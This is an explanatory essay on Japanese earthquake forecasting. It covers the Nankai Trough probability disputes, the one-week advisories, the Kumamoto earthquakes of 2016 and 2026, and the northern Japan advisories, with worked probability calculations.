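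The Japanese government publishes the probability of a large earthquake on this fault in the next 30 years, and since 2019 it has also had a system of public notices that last about a week. Unlike the Italian authorities at L'Aquila, it decided beforehand which events would trigger a notice and what it would ask people to do.

The official worst case is 298,000 deaths and economic losses of up to 292 trillion yen. The government wants to cut the deaths by 80% within ten years. It set the same target about a decade earlier, when the estimate was 323,000, and has made little progress. The worst case assumes an earthquake of about magnitude 9, the largest that planners consider possible, whereas the 30-year probability of 80% covers any earthquake from magnitude 8 to 9. The chance of 298,000 deaths is therefore not 80%, and nobody has published an official probability for the worst case alone.

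### Dating the next earthquake from a harbour

Until 2025, the official 30-year probability came from the time-predictable model, which assumes that strain on a fault builds up at a steady rate and that the fault slips whenever the strain reaches a fixed limit. A bigger earthquake releases more strain, so the fault takes longer to reach the limit again. The model can therefore predict roughly when the next earthquake will come from the size of the last one, but not how big it will be.

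The measure of size is how far each earthquake lifted the harbour at Murotsu, on the island of Shikoku, where historical records of the uplift survive. These are the current estimates, with their standard deviations, from the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *南海トラフの地震活動の長期評価（第二版一部改訂）について* (2025), the official outline of the latest revision:

| Earthquake | Uplift at Murotsu | Years until the next |
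|---|---|---|
| 1707 | 1.83 ± 0.51 m | 147 |
| 1854 | 1.13 ± 0.52 m | 91 |
| 1946 | 1.02 ± 0.06 m | not yet known |

Dividing uplift by waiting time gives 1.24 cm a year after 1707 and 1.24 cm a year after 1854. If the same rate holds now, the wait after 1946 should be

1.02 m / 0.0124 m a year ≈ 82 years

which points to 2028. The two rates agree remarkably well, but there are only two of them, and the older uplifts are very uncertain. If the true uplift in 1707 was one standard deviation higher or lower, the rate from that earthquake alone would put the next one anywhere between 2010 and 2060.

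The government's Earthquake Research Committee, working with older uplift values, arrived at 88.2 years. It did not treat this as a date. It used 88.2 years as the average interval in a renewal model of the kind described earlier. In this version, called the Brownian passage time model, strain grows steadily but with random fluctuations, so the intervals scatter around the average. If T years have already passed, the chance of an earthquake in the next 30 is

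P = (F(T + 30) − F(T)) / (1 − F(T))

where F(T) is the share of intervals that are shorter than T years. With an average of 88.2 years and a scatter of 20%, this gives 69% for January 2013, when 67 years had passed, and 82% for January 2025. The committee allowed for a scatter of either 20% or 24%, and published 60–70% in 2013 and about 80% in January 2025. The probability rose because twelve more years had passed without an earthquake, and not because anyone had found new signs of danger.

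### Two answers since September 2025

In 2024, Hashimoto and colleagues published an estimate of the error in the 1707 uplift, which the official calculation had left out. The committee then re-examined the records for all three earthquakes. It also addressed a contradiction in its method. It had put the result of the time-predictable model, which assumes that earthquakes release different amounts of strain, into a renewal model, which assumes that they all release the same amount.

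The replacement model lets the build-up of strain fluctuate and the amount released vary from one earthquake to the next. The committee ran the calculation 100,000 times with different plausible inputs. The central 70% of the results ran from about 60% to "about 90% or higher", the committee's wording for 94.5% or more. Even if the model is right, there is a 30% chance that the probability lies outside the published range.

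The committee also published a second probability, 20–50%, which does not use the harbour data. It is based only on the dates of the six Nankai earthquakes since 1361, a period in which historians have probably not missed any. Most other plate-boundary faults around Japan also have official probabilities based only on earthquake dates.

The two methods differ mainly in the average interval. The five intervals since 1361 average 117 years. Replacing 88.2 with 117 in the formula above, with the same scatter, lowers the probability for January 2025 from 82% to 38%.

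To compare either range with a one-week notice, we can convert it at a constant rate, as in the first section:

| Method | 30 years | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and uplift | 60–90% or higher | 0.06–0.15% |
| Dates only | 20–50% | 0.014–0.044% |

These weekly figures are probably too high for the present, because in both models the weekly probability is still rising, so more of the 30-year risk falls in the later years. For a week in January 2025, the simplified calculation gives about 0.065% with an average interval of 88 years and 0.009% with 117. These results differ by a factor of seven, compared with a factor of about two between the two methods over 30 years.

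### Why officials stress the higher figure

Critics had asked whether the official probability was inflated, since Nankai was the only fault for which the committee used the time-predictable model. They suspected that the high figure had been kept because it encouraged people to prepare.

The committee's account partly supports them. In 2013 it also calculated a probability of 10–30% from the dates of past earthquakes alone. It could not say which method was scientifically better, and it kept the time-predictable model because the first edition, in 2001, had used it. It put the lower figure in the explanatory notes, while the higher one appeared in the main text and was updated every year. As late as April 2024, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's English summary, *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* (2024), gave only the 70–80% figure.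 When the committee finally put both figures in the main text, it cited comments from experts and questions in parliament about the missing lower figure.

The committee still says it cannot choose between the two methods on scientific grounds. It notes that both put Nankai in the highest of its three ranks. That rank starts at 26%, although the lower range starts at 20%. The committee strongly recommends that authorities tell the public the rank. If they need a number, it advises them to stress the higher range, on the principle of "when in doubt, act". It says plans based on the old 80% remain valid because the higher range includes that figure.

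The critics are right about the present emphasis, because the committee openly justifies it by its effect on preparedness. This does not prove that preparedness also determined the 2013 decision, for which the recorded reason was continuity with the earlier edition.

Choosing the higher probability out of caution also counts that caution twice, because the cost-loss rule already allows for an enormous loss by setting a low threshold for action. This hardly matters for building codes or tsunami shelters, which either figure would justify. It matters more when officials divide money between regions, because the figures for other faults come from dates alone, so only Nankai's 20–50% is comparable with them.

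Local leaders disliked having two figures. The mayor of Shizuoka, Takashi Namba, called the result "extremely confusing" for citizens, according to Tokyo Weekender. But the confusion came from a real disagreement that wasn't visible in the single figure used for the previous twelve years.

### The one-week notices

Japan's earlier plan, under a 1978 law, relied on scientists detecting the approach of a great earthquake at the eastern end of the trough, so that the government could declare an emergency before it struck. In 2017 a government working group concluded that nobody could make predictions that reliable. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) then introduced the present notices, which it calls Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information. The full system started in May 2019, and Japan later set up a similar one for its northern coast.

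The Seismological Society of Japan's *地震学的視点で捉える南海トラフ地震の臨時情報と防災対策のこれから* (2026), a collection of papers by people who designed, ran or opposed the system, describes how it works. If an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more occurs in or near the expected source area, or if instruments suggest unusual slow slip on the plate boundary, JMA announces an investigation. After an earthquake this takes 5 to 30 minutes. A panel of experts then meets, and JMA announces the outcome, at the earliest about two hours after the earthquake. There are three possible outcomes:

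| Outcome | Trigger | What the government asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary in the source area | One week of advance evacuation where a tsunami would arrive too soon to escape, then a week of extra care |
| Advisory | Magnitude 7.0 or more in or near the source area | One week of extra readiness, with daily life continuing |
| Advisory | Unusual slow slip on the boundary | The same, until the slip has stopped and about as long again has passed |
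| Investigation closed | None of these | No special measures |

During an advisory, people should check their evacuation route, secure furniture, and keep medicine, water and identity documents ready to take. Safety tips, a website with disaster advice in English, also tells them to be ready to leave as soon as a tsunami warning sounds.

The designers were thinking of earthquakes like those of 1854, when the eastern half of the trough ruptured and the western half followed about 30 hours later. In 1944 the eastern half also ruptured first, but the western half followed two years later. After such a "half rupture", the undamaged half of the region would have to keep working, partly to help the other half, while preparing for its own earthquake. The government therefore limits advance evacuation to places where residents would not have time to escape. At Tomoura, a port in Tokushima Prefecture,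 the worst-case tsunami would arrive in four minutes. The ground would shake for most of that time, leaving residents about one minute to get away.

Yoshinari Hayashi, who studies disaster preparedness at Kansai University, writes that the planners based the one-week limit on how long society could tolerate the disruption, not on seismology. A one-week advisory would have covered the second earthquake of 1854 but not the one in 1946.

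Katsuhiko Ishibashi, the seismologist whose 1976 warning about Suruga Bay led to the old prediction system, wants to abolish the notices. He considers the alert useless because JMA would issue tsunami warnings within two or three minutes of a magnitude 8 earthquake, and people along the coast would already be evacuating. Anyone who waited two hours for the panel could be dead by then. He proposes treating the first earthquake as the signal. His argument is a good reason not to wait for the panel, but someone would still have to tell evacuees whether to go home once the tsunami warning had ended.

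### Where the weekly odds come from

The official odds come from counting earthquakes around the world. Of 103 earthquakes of about magnitude 8, seven (6.8%) were followed within a week by another of magnitude 8 or more. Of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7.0 or more between 1904 and 2014, six (0.4%, or about 1 in 240) were followed within a week by one of magnitude 7.8 or more within 50 km.

Ishibashi objects that these counts mix faults that behave very differently. On his reading of the Nankai record, the trough usually ruptures along its whole length at once. In the three known cases where the rupture stopped halfway (1361, 1854 and 1944), the other half always ruptured later, twice within about two days. That would make the chance 67% rather than 7%, although he admits that three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate.

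Fukushima, Nishikawa and Kano (2023), in *High probability of successive occurrence of Nankai megathrust earthquakes*, combined the worldwide statistics with the local history. They estimated that after one great Nankai earthquake, the chance of another within a week was about 2% to 77%, or roughly 100 to 3,600 times the normal chance. The range is so wide because there are few past cases and they differ a great deal. Even the low end would justify moving people out of a place like Tomoura for the week, but the range is too wide to be much help to a city deciding whether to close its schools and factories.

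The official counts don't use the 30-year probability, so halving it would leave the odds at 7 in 103 and 6 in 1,437. Because the counts are worldwide, they treat Nankai as an average place where large earthquakes happen, whether its next one is almost due or a century away. The method that Agnew and Jones devised for California, by contrast, includes the long-run probability of a major earthquake on the particular fault.

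The long-run figure does affect how officials describe the odds. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chairs both JMA's panel and the Earthquake Research Committee, writes that the chance is about 100 times normal after a magnitude 8 earthquake and several times normal after a magnitude 7. Dividing the 6.8% weekly chance after a magnitude 8 by 100 gives a normal weekly chance of about 0.07%, which fits the higher 30-year range. With the lower range, the same odds would be about 150 to 480 times normal after a magnitude 8, and 9 to 29 times normal after a magnitude 7. The odds themselves are a better guide to what to do than these multiples, because the public could hear the same 0.4% chance after a magnitude 7 described as "several times" or "more than ten times" normal, depending on which side of the harbour dispute officials accept.

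The Japan Meteorological Agency's monthly bulletins distinguish the two probabilities in the same way. The December 2025 bulletin, *南海トラフ地震関連解説情報について* (2025), reports no change that would make a great earthquake more likely than in normal times. A note adds that the 30-year probability is high even in normal times.

To include the long-run estimate in the weekly odds, forecasters would have to take a probability gain from the worldwide records and multiply Nankai's own weekly probability by it. That would require choosing between the two 30-year ranges, which they can avoid by using the worldwide counts directly.

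### August 2024: the first advisory

At 16:42 on 8 August 2024, an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck off Kyushu, at the south-western edge of the source area. JMA announced an investigation at about 17:00, and the panel met at 17:30. The advisory threshold uses moment magnitude, which measures the slip on the fault and takes longer to calculate than the first published figure. The panel compared results from several Japanese and foreign institutions and settled on 7.0, the minimum for an advisory. JMA issued the advisory at 19:15.

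The panel put the chance of a larger earthquake at one in a few hundred, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *What Is Japan’s Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory?* (2024). No great earthquake had occurred when the government ended its call for extra care at 17:00 on 15 August. With odds of 1 in 240, that outcome is almost no evidence for or against the advisory.

Few people had understood the system beforehand. In Kochi Prefecture, which faces the trough, only about 30% of residents had known that it existed. Hayashi surveyed people in eight prefectures before and after the advisory, with 3,200 respondents in each of the first three rounds and 2,401 in the last:

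| | July 2023 | August 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the notices well | 15% | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Think a great earthquake within a week of an advisory is at least 50% likely | 62% | 30% | 50% | 48% |

Many people seem to have learned from the week without an earthquake that an advisory is not a prediction, but much of that understanding had faded within five months. Even when understanding was highest, almost a third of respondents overestimated the chance of an earthquake by a factor of more than a hundred.

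The advisory led to little lasting preparation. Of the 18 measures Hayashi asked about, four became more common by nearly ten percentage points: storing food, storing water, and having emergency bags and emergency toilets. Securing furniture and checking evacuation sites, which do more to save lives during the earthquake, became hardly any more common.

The advisory mainly disrupted travel and tourism. Some towns closed their beaches, many tourists cancelled hotel bookings, and railways suspended some trains and slowed others, including those on part of the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The government had asked people to carry on with daily life, and Ishibashi calls these responses overreactions. But Naoya Sekiya, a specialist in disaster information, complained that officials made the warning too weak because they were afraid of causing panic.

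The cost-loss rule suggests that location matters most. If the chance of the earthquake is 1 in 240, giving up a beach holiday worth 100,000 yen makes sense if it would avoid a loss of at least 24 million yen when the earthquake happens. That is a reasonable precaution for a family on a low beach with a few minutes to reach high ground, but it makes no sense for a family staying at a hotel in the hills. A general instruction to continue as normal was therefore a poor guide for the people most exposed to a tsunami.

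An advisory does not call for advance evacuation, but in a survey of 96 care homes for the elderly, 11 tried to evacuate and seven said they had wanted to but could not. Even under an alert, 64 of the 96 said they would not or could not evacuate, because they had nowhere suitable to take their residents and feared that moving them would harm them. The government has since revised its guidelines and arranged for JMA and the Cabinet Office to explain future notices together, but neither change provides care homes with suitable places to take their residents.

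Ishibashi also doubts that the earthquake raised the risk. Earthquakes of around magnitude 7 are common off that part of Kyushu, and since at least the seventeenth century none has come shortly before a Nankai earthquake. But if the chance of a great earthquake following each one is 1 in 240, dozens could easily pass without one, so the local record cannot rule out the official odds. He has a stronger objection to the worldwide count, which is based on only six cases, among them earthquakes in the Kuril Islands and Vanuatu. Nobody knows how well those six represent Nankai.

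### January 2025 and November 2026: no advisory

On 13 January 2025, another earthquake struck close to the first, with an initial magnitude of 6.9. According to *愛知県地震概況*, a regional summary for 2025 by the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), the earthquake struck at 21:19, and JMA announced an investigation at 21:55 and ended it at 23:45. The moment magnitude was only 6.7. JMA stated that the earthquake had not raised the chance of a great Nankai earthquake above its normal level.

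Ishibashi finds it physically incomprehensible that a 7.0 should raise the danger when a 6.7 in almost the same place does not. We can estimate the difference with the aftershock equation from the previous section, in which the chance of a given large earthquake falls by a factor of 10^0.91 for each unit of magnitude the first earthquake loses. If a 7.0 means 0.4%, a 6.7 means

0.42% × 10^(−0.91 × 0.3) ≈ 0.22%

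which is half as much, but still above either estimate of the normal weekly chance. Any system with a threshold will treat two similar earthquakes differently, and JMA was right to follow the rule it had published. But it would have been more accurate to say that the added risk was too small for an advisory than to say that there was none.

At 1:04 a.m. on 8 November 2026, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck central Japan, less than a week after the government had opened a new disaster management agency. It produced the strongest shaking in Aichi Prefecture since 1997 and injured 24 people there and in neighbouring Shizuoka. The epicentre was inside the expected source area of a great Nankai earthquake, and many people asked whether that earthquake was next.

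The earthquake's magnitude was far below 6.8, so it could not trigger an advisory. NOWnews' *日本中部規模5.7地震釀23傷！震央位南海海槽震源區 氣象廳回應* reports that JMA thought the earthquake had not noticeably affected the plate boundary because it was too small and occurred 41 km down, inside the oceanic plate rather than on the contact between the plates. JMA did warn that shaking of similar strength could recur within a week. Whether inland earthquakes become more frequent in the decades before a Nankai earthquake is a separate question.

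JMA's panel also examined the magnitude 5.7 earthquake and found no change to suggest that a Nankai earthquake had become more likely. The same scaling as before supports this finding. It gives an added chance of about 0.03%, and the earthquake's depth makes even that figure doubtful. On the higher long-run estimate, the increase would be too small to stand out from the normal weekly chance.

Hirata made a stronger claim in public than the panel, which had found only that the odds had not visibly changed. According to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*, he predicted that "yesterday's earthquake will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake". Unlike the official at L'Aquila, he immediately added that a Nankai earthquake could still happen, and asked people to be ready for one at any time.

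## Damaging inland earthquakes: western Japan, and Kumamoto in 2016 and 2026

According to an old claim, large inland earthquakes in western Japan are more frequent from about 50 years before a great Nankai Trough earthquake until about 10 years after it. Shikakura, Fukahata and Hirahara (2014) trace the idea to work by Utsu in 1974 and to Hori and Oike's *A Statistical Model of Temporal Variation of Seismicity in the Inner Zone* (1996).

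In the twentieth century, damaging inland earthquakes in western Japan seem at first sight to have clustered around the great Nankai earthquakes of 1944 and 1946. Between 1927 and 1948, four inland earthquakes, at Kita-Tango, Tottori, Mikawa and Fukui, each killed more than 1,000 people. No inland earthquake in the region killed as many again until 1995, when a magnitude 7.3 earthquake at Kobe killed more than 6,400.

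### How the trough could affect inland faults

In 1999 Hori and Oike published *A physical mechanism for temporal variation in seismicity in Southwest Japan*, to explain a correlation that researchers had reported in records going back to 868. Explanations of this kind depend on stress. East–west compression drives most of the inland faults around Kyoto and Osaka, as Shikakura and colleagues explain, but the plate descending at the Nankai Trough also changes the load on them. Seismologists measure the effect on a particular fault as

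ΔCFS = Δτ + μ′ Δσ

Here Δτ is the change in stress along the fault in the direction it slips. Δσ is the change in stress across the fault, positive if it unclamps the two sides, and μ′ is the friction between them. The total is called the Coulomb stress change, and a positive value brings the fault closer to slipping.

While the plate boundary is locked, the descending plate pushes steadily on the land and brings some inland faults closer to failure. A great earthquake removes that push within minutes. The faults it relaxes may then need decades of renewed loading before they begin to fail again, which would explain the quiet period. The same earthquake brings faults at other angles closer to failure, and some of those might break within ten years of it. Hot rock at depth keeps flowing long after the earthquake, which continues to change the stress on the faults. *Coulomb stress change on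 inland faults during megathrust earthquake cycle* includes this flow in its model and examines how the stress change varies with a fault's location and type.

The mechanism is plausible, but the historical evidence for the pattern is limited. Hori and Oike's 1996 results differed by region. In northern Kinki, the area around the old capital, Kyoto, they could use records from the ninth century onwards, and earthquake activity peaked before the great Nankai earthquakes. For the wider Inner Zone, the northern side of south-western Japan, the records were good enough only after the seventeenth century, and they found no significant change before the Nankai earthquakes. The wider test therefore covers three or four Nankai earthquakes at most. Kumamoto is about 500 km from Kyoto, so the better-supported result, from northern Kinki, is weak evidence for the pattern there.

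The time window is also wide. It runs from 50 years before a Nankai earthquake to ten years after one, 60 years in all, and only 90 years separated the Nankai earthquakes of 1854 and 1944. Two-thirds of the inland earthquakes between those dates should have fallen in the window by chance. The deadliest of them, the Nobi earthquake of 1891, killed more than 7,000 people and came three years before the window opened. Researchers also chose the window after looking at the records, so those records cannot be used to test it. The 1995 Kobe earthquake will count in favour of the claim if the next Nankai earthquake comes by 2045. If the interval after 1946 is 117 years, the average since 1361, Kobe will have come 68 years before the next Nankai earthquake, outside the window.

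Even if inland earthquakes always became more frequent before a Nankai earthquake, the increase would do little to narrow down its date. If they were frequent throughout the last 50 years of every 117-year cycle and at no other time, noticing the increase would multiply the probability of a Nankai earthquake by at most 117/50, or 2.3. The official probability, which is based on the dates of past earthquakes and rises with the years since 1946, already includes much of that gain.

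The claim does support decades of preparation for the inland earthquakes themselves. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake is small only compared with a magnitude 9, which releases about 350 times as much energy. The Kobe earthquake killed far more people than the 1946 Nankai earthquake because its fault ran beneath a crowded city.

### Kumamoto, April 2016

On the evening of 14 April 2016, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto Prefecture, on the island of Kyushu. In the town of Mashiki it reached 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, which measures how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. (The scale divides levels 5 and 6 into lower and upper halves.)

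The next afternoon, JMA published a forecast for the three days from 4 p.m. on 15 April. It gave a 20% chance of an aftershock with shaking of intensity lower 6 or more somewhere in the area, and a 40% chance of upper 5 or more. Less than ten hours into that period, at 1:25 a.m. on 16 April, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck, and Mashiki recorded intensity 7 for the second time in 28 hours.

A 20% chance of strong shaking was a serious warning, and strong shaking came. But an aftershock is by definition smaller than the mainshock, so the word "aftershock" implied that the worst was over. A family whose house had survived the first earthquake could reasonably conclude that it would survive any that followed, and go back inside to sleep.

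We can use the aftershock equation from California to estimate the risk that the word left out. By the time the forecast period began, about 18 hours had passed since the first earthquake. Adding up the equation's time term over the following three days gives 1.47, so the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more was about

10^(−1.67) × 1.47 ≈ 0.03

or 3%. For magnitude 7.3 or more it was about 0.6%. Japanese sequences may differ from Californian ones, and the equation does not use the fact that the first earthquake was beside another large fault. Still, JMA could have told residents that there was a chance of a few per cent that a larger earthquake was on its way. Some of them would probably have stayed outdoors for another night.

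In August 2016 the government's Earthquake Research Committee recommended that JMA stop using the word "aftershock" in these warnings, because the word suggested that nothing larger would follow. JMA now says "earthquakes" instead. In the first week after a large earthquake, it tells people in the worst-hit area to be ready for shaking as strong as they have already felt. It usually adds that in the past, one or two large earthquakes in ten were followed by another of about the same size.

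JMA used the new approach after the earthquake of 28 July 2026. According to Sing Tao Headline's *熊本地震︱專家：10年前「未破裂區段」恐再釋放 本次災害範圍或較2016更南擴* (2026), JMA warned that shaking could reach intensity 7 again within a week and reminded people that the second earthquake in 2016 was larger than the first. A magnitude 6.1 earthquake came 41 minutes after the first, but this time no larger earthquake followed.

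The new wording is better, but following it can expose people to other dangers. According to yam News, 278 people died because of the 2016 earthquakes, 228 of them from indirect causes such as illness or exhaustion in the months afterwards. In 2026 a woman in her seventies who was sheltering in her car died of suspected heatstroke. People advised to stay out of damaged buildings for a week therefore need somewhere safe to stay.

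### The part that had not broken

The magnitude 7.3 earthquake of 2016 was mainly on the Futagawa fault. The magnitude 6.5 earthquake before it came from the north-eastern end of the Hinagu fault zone, which joins the Futagawa at Mashiki and runs 81 km south-west, past the city of Yatsushiro. The ground broke along about 28 km of the Futagawa and only 6 km of the Hinagu, and most of the Hinagu zone had not moved.

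The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, the government body to which the committee belongs, had published its first evaluation of these faults in 2002. Its 2013 tables gave the Hinagu section, the middle part of the zone, an "almost 0% to 6%" chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. The range is wide because geologists know little about the fault's history. They estimate that it ruptures every 3,600 to 11,000 years on average and last ruptured between 2,000 and 8,400 years ago. Depending on which of these figures are right, the next rupture could be anywhere from thousands of years overdue to thousands of years away.

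A 6% chance is high for an inland fault in Japan, where any fault with a chance of 3% or more gets the top rating, S. The Headquarters has calculated that the chance just before the Kobe earthquake was between 0.02% and 8%, and points out that probabilities will always look small for faults with such long intervals between earthquakes.

Experts repeatedly warned after 2016 that the southern part of the Hinagu zone was almost unbroken, according to The Straits Times' *Unruptured fault from 2016 likely behind powerful Japan temblor*. Shinji Toda, a seismologist at Tohoku University, found that earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more near the fault were more than twice as frequent as before the 2016 earthquakes. In April 2026, shortly before the tenth anniversary, the committee's chairman, Kazushige Obara, urged people at a press conference to watch for earthquakes near the zone. Mynavi News described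 his warning in *熊本で震度7、多数の死傷者 10年前の地震の断層の「割れ残り」か* (2026), published the day after the fault broke.

None of this had changed the official probability, which was still "almost 0% to 6%" in July 2026. The standard calculation uses the dates of past ruptures on the fault, so it leaves out stress from a neighbouring earthquake and any increase in small ones. If the chance of a large earthquake rises in proportion to the number of small ones, as it does in ETAS, twice as many small ones would raise the 6% to about 12%. That is a substantial change for a 30-year plan, but it would not have justified an alert. Even 12% in 30 years is about 1 in 12,000 for a single week, and the rate of small earthquakes had been high for years, so it gave no reason to expect a large one in July 2026 rather than in any other month.

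The magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck at 4:27 p.m. on 28 July at a depth of 16 km. Seismic intensity reached 7 in the city of Uki and the town of Hikawa. That evening a JMA official said that any connection with the 2016 earthquakes was still unknown. The next day Obara said it was reasonable to call the 2016 and 2026 events related because they had occurred in adjacent areas of the same fault zone (*Kumamoto Quake Tied to Fault Zone behind 2016 Temblors*, 2026).

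An earlier official estimate also suggests that the two earthquakes were not independent. In 2013 the Headquarters put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more on a fault in or around Kyushu at 30–42% in 30 years. If such earthquakes occurred independently at a constant rate, the chance of two or more in the following 13 years would have been only about 2%. The second is less surprising if the first helped to cause it. Under the definitions used for earthquakes in a single sequence, the magnitude 7.3 earthquake of 2016 was not a foreshock of the smaller magnitude 7.1 earthquake ten years later, but it probably raised the risk of the later one.

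The experts were right about the area, but the earthquake was smaller than the magnitude 7.5 in the official evaluation, releasing about a quarter of the energy of an earthquake that size. It also extended beyond unbroken ground. *令和８年（2026年）熊本地震 断層について* (2026), by Masayuki Yoshimi, a researcher at Japan's national geological institute, maps the aftershocks in both the Hinagu section and the section to its north-east, part of which had already moved in 2016.

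Yasuhiro Kumahara of Hiroshima University and Yoshiya Iwasa of Fukuoka University of Education examined 148 places along the fault in five days. They found surface breaks over about 38 km, according to HK01's *熊本7月強震斷層位置與10年前完全相同* (2026). About 7 km of this was exactly where the ground had broken ten years before. That stretch had moved in both 2016 earthquakes and then crept for seven years before it moved again. Kumahara said this differed from the conventional view of active faults. A renewal model would have given this stretch a very low chance of slipping again so soon. It may have moved only because the adjacent rupture carried it along, but a forecast that treated it as safe would have been wrong.

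### A correct warning without a date

The long-run warning could have saved lives only through work done beforehand, mainly on buildings, because it gave no one a reason to leave home on 28 July in particular. Such work is worth doing even at low probabilities. Suppose strengthening a house costs 2 million yen. If the chance of a severe earthquake during the next 30 years is 6%, the work pays for itself if it would prevent at least 33 million yen of losses in that earthquake, counting injuries and deaths as well as damage to the house. If the chance is 0.5%, it would have to prevent at least 400 million yen of losses. An owner who read "almost 0% to 6%" could therefore have justified either strengthening the house or leaving it as it was. But strengthening protects a house against earthquakes on every nearby fault, so the chance of severe shaking from any source is a better guide than the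 figure for the Hinagu section alone.

There is good evidence that stronger houses are less likely to collapse in earthquakes. Engineers surveyed wooden houses in the worst-hit part of Mashiki after the 2016 earthquakes. About 28% of those built before the stricter building code of 1981 had collapsed, compared with about 9% of those built between then and 2000, and 2% of newer ones. Age and decay may explain part of this large difference, but the houses were all in the same town and went through the same two earthquakes.

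It is much harder to show that the warnings about the Hinagu fault led anyone to strengthen a house. The 2026 earthquake damaged more than 53,000 homes, according to KBC's *住宅被害は5万3000軒超 熊本地震から1カ月* (2026), but that count does not separate strengthened houses from others. To measure the warnings' effect, researchers would have to compare how many owners near the fault and in similar towns elsewhere had strengthened their houses, and then how the houses performed.

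The death toll is not enough to decide the question either. The prefecture counted 39 deaths on 17 August but 38 on 28 August, according to KBC. *1st Disaster-Related Death Recognized over Kumamoto Quake* (2026) reports that the toll returned to 39 on 9 November, when the city of Yatsushiro certified the first indirect death. Of the 39, 36 died directly from the earthquake, compared with 50 in 2016. But the 2016 deaths came from two earthquakes, the larger of which struck at night, when most people were at home. The 2026 earthquake struck a different area on a weekday afternoon. Comparing the full tolls, 39 in 2026 and 278 in 2016, would be even more misleading, because officials can keep certifying indirect deaths for years.

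Sing Tao Headline's *熊本地震｜累計38死6重傷近3700棟房屋受損 1女車上中暑亡或成首宗「災害關聯死」* (2026) lists the locations of 34 deaths. Nine were at a paper mill in Yatsushiro, where a chimney collapsed, and seven were at a shopping centre in the town of Kashima, where an explosion followed the earthquake. Nearly half of these deaths were at two large workplaces, which a programme for strengthening houses would not have covered. A warning that identifies a fault 30 years ahead gives the owners of such sites time to inspect chimneys and gas pipes, but this helps only if somebody requires the inspections.

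The committee estimated that the 2026 rupture was about 30 km long. Sing Tao Headline's *熊本地震︱专家揭「S级」警戒或再有7.3级强震 福冈成另一高风险区域* (2026) reports that it left some of the fault zone's Hinagu section unruptured and did not reach the section under the Yatsushiro Sea. The official probability of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.3 on the Yatsushiro Sea section within 30 years is 0–16%. Even the upper figure is only about 1 in 9,000 for an ordinary week. The nearby 2026 earthquake has probably raised the probability above that, but there is no official estimate of the increase yet.

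## Northern Japan's one-per-cent advisories of 2025 and 2026

On 9 March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Sanriku, the Pacific coast of north-eastern Honshu. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake (9.1 by the USGS's estimate) followed two days later and left more than 20,000 people dead or missing, mostly because of the tsunami. Japan then had no public advisory to tell people on that coast that one earthquake had made a larger one more likely. It introduced one in December 2022 and has issued it twice, in December 2025 and April 2026. Both times, officials put the chance of a great earthquake within a week at about 1%.

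### The trigger and the advice

The advisory concerns the Japan Trench and the Kuril Trench, where the Pacific plate descends beneath northern Japan. JMA issues it after an earthquake of moment magnitude (Mw) 7.0 or more in the area where planners expect a great earthquake to start, which runs from the sea off Nemuro, in eastern Hokkaido, to the sea off Iwate Prefecture. An earthquake outside this area also counts if it is less than L kilometres away, where

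log₁₀ L = 0.5 Mw − 1.85

This makes L about 45 km for Mw 7.0 and 141 km for Mw 8.0. The rule needs only a location and a magnitude, so JMA doesn't have to convene a panel, as it does for the Nankai Trough. Obtaining a reliable moment magnitude still takes about two hours.

The advisory covers 182 municipalities in seven prefectures, from Hokkaido to Chiba, where the largest earthquakes that planners consider possible would bring a tsunami of at least 3 m or shaking of intensity lower 6 or more. The advisory lasts for 168 hours from the earthquake, rounded up to the next full hour. People are supposed to carry on as normal but be ready to leave the moment they feel shaking or hear a tsunami warning. The Cabinet Office's expert panel, which worked out the advice in 2022, suggested sleeping in clothes fit for running outside, keeping an emergency bag by the pillow and turning up the volume on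 mobile phones.

The government does not ask anyone to evacuate in advance, even if the first earthquake is an Mw 8.0. The panel estimated that the chance of another great earthquake within a week of one that size is about one in ten. At the Nankai Trough, similar odds would lead to a week of evacuation in places where people could not outrun the tsunami. The panel gave two main reasons for the difference: nobody knows of a case in which half of the northern source area ruptured and the other half soon followed, and evacuation would stop part of the economy.

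Neither reason helps people in the most exposed places. According to the Cabinet Office's reference slides, a tsunami could reach parts of the coasts of Hokkaido, Aomori and Iwate within ten minutes. The panel answered that great earthquakes usually come without any advisory, so these places need evacuation towers, better escape routes or a new site for the town. That is the right long-term policy, but until those measures are in place, a one-in-ten chance is as good a reason to leave for the week as it would be on the Nankai coast.

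### Where the 1% comes from

According to JMA's release of 20 April 2026, 19 of the world's 1,529 earthquakes of Mw 7.0 or more between 1904 and 2021, or 1.2%, had another of Mw 7.8 or more within 500 km and seven days. JMA set the threshold at 7.8 rather than 8.0 to allow for errors in the magnitudes of old earthquakes. The December advisory used an earlier version of the catalogue, with 17 cases out of 1,477, also 1.2%.

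Of the 19 great earthquakes, 16 came within three days, so a three-day advisory would have covered most of them with less than half the disruption. Another eight came between the eighth day and the thirtieth, a chance of about 0.16% a week, so most of the added danger has passed when the advisory ends. The panel chose a week because the danger falls with time while precautions become harder to keep up, and because the Nankai advisory already lasted a week.

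Officials put the chance in a normal week at about 0.1%. In their joint release of December 2025, the Cabinet Office and JMA derived this from the 80% chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Nemuro within 30 years. Converting 80% at a constant rate, as in the first section, gives 0.10% a week. A more recent Cabinet Office sheet gives a 30-year figure of 90%, which converts to 0.15% a week, although the sheet still lists "about 0.1%". The chance during an advisory is therefore about 12 times the normal chance on the older figure and 8 times on the newer one, and officials round this to ten.

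A larger problem with "ten times" is that the two percentages cover different areas. The 0.1% is for a single stretch of the trench, at the north-eastern end of the source area, whereas the 1% is for any great earthquake within 500 km of the first one. Including the rest of the trench would raise the normal chance and so lower the multiple.

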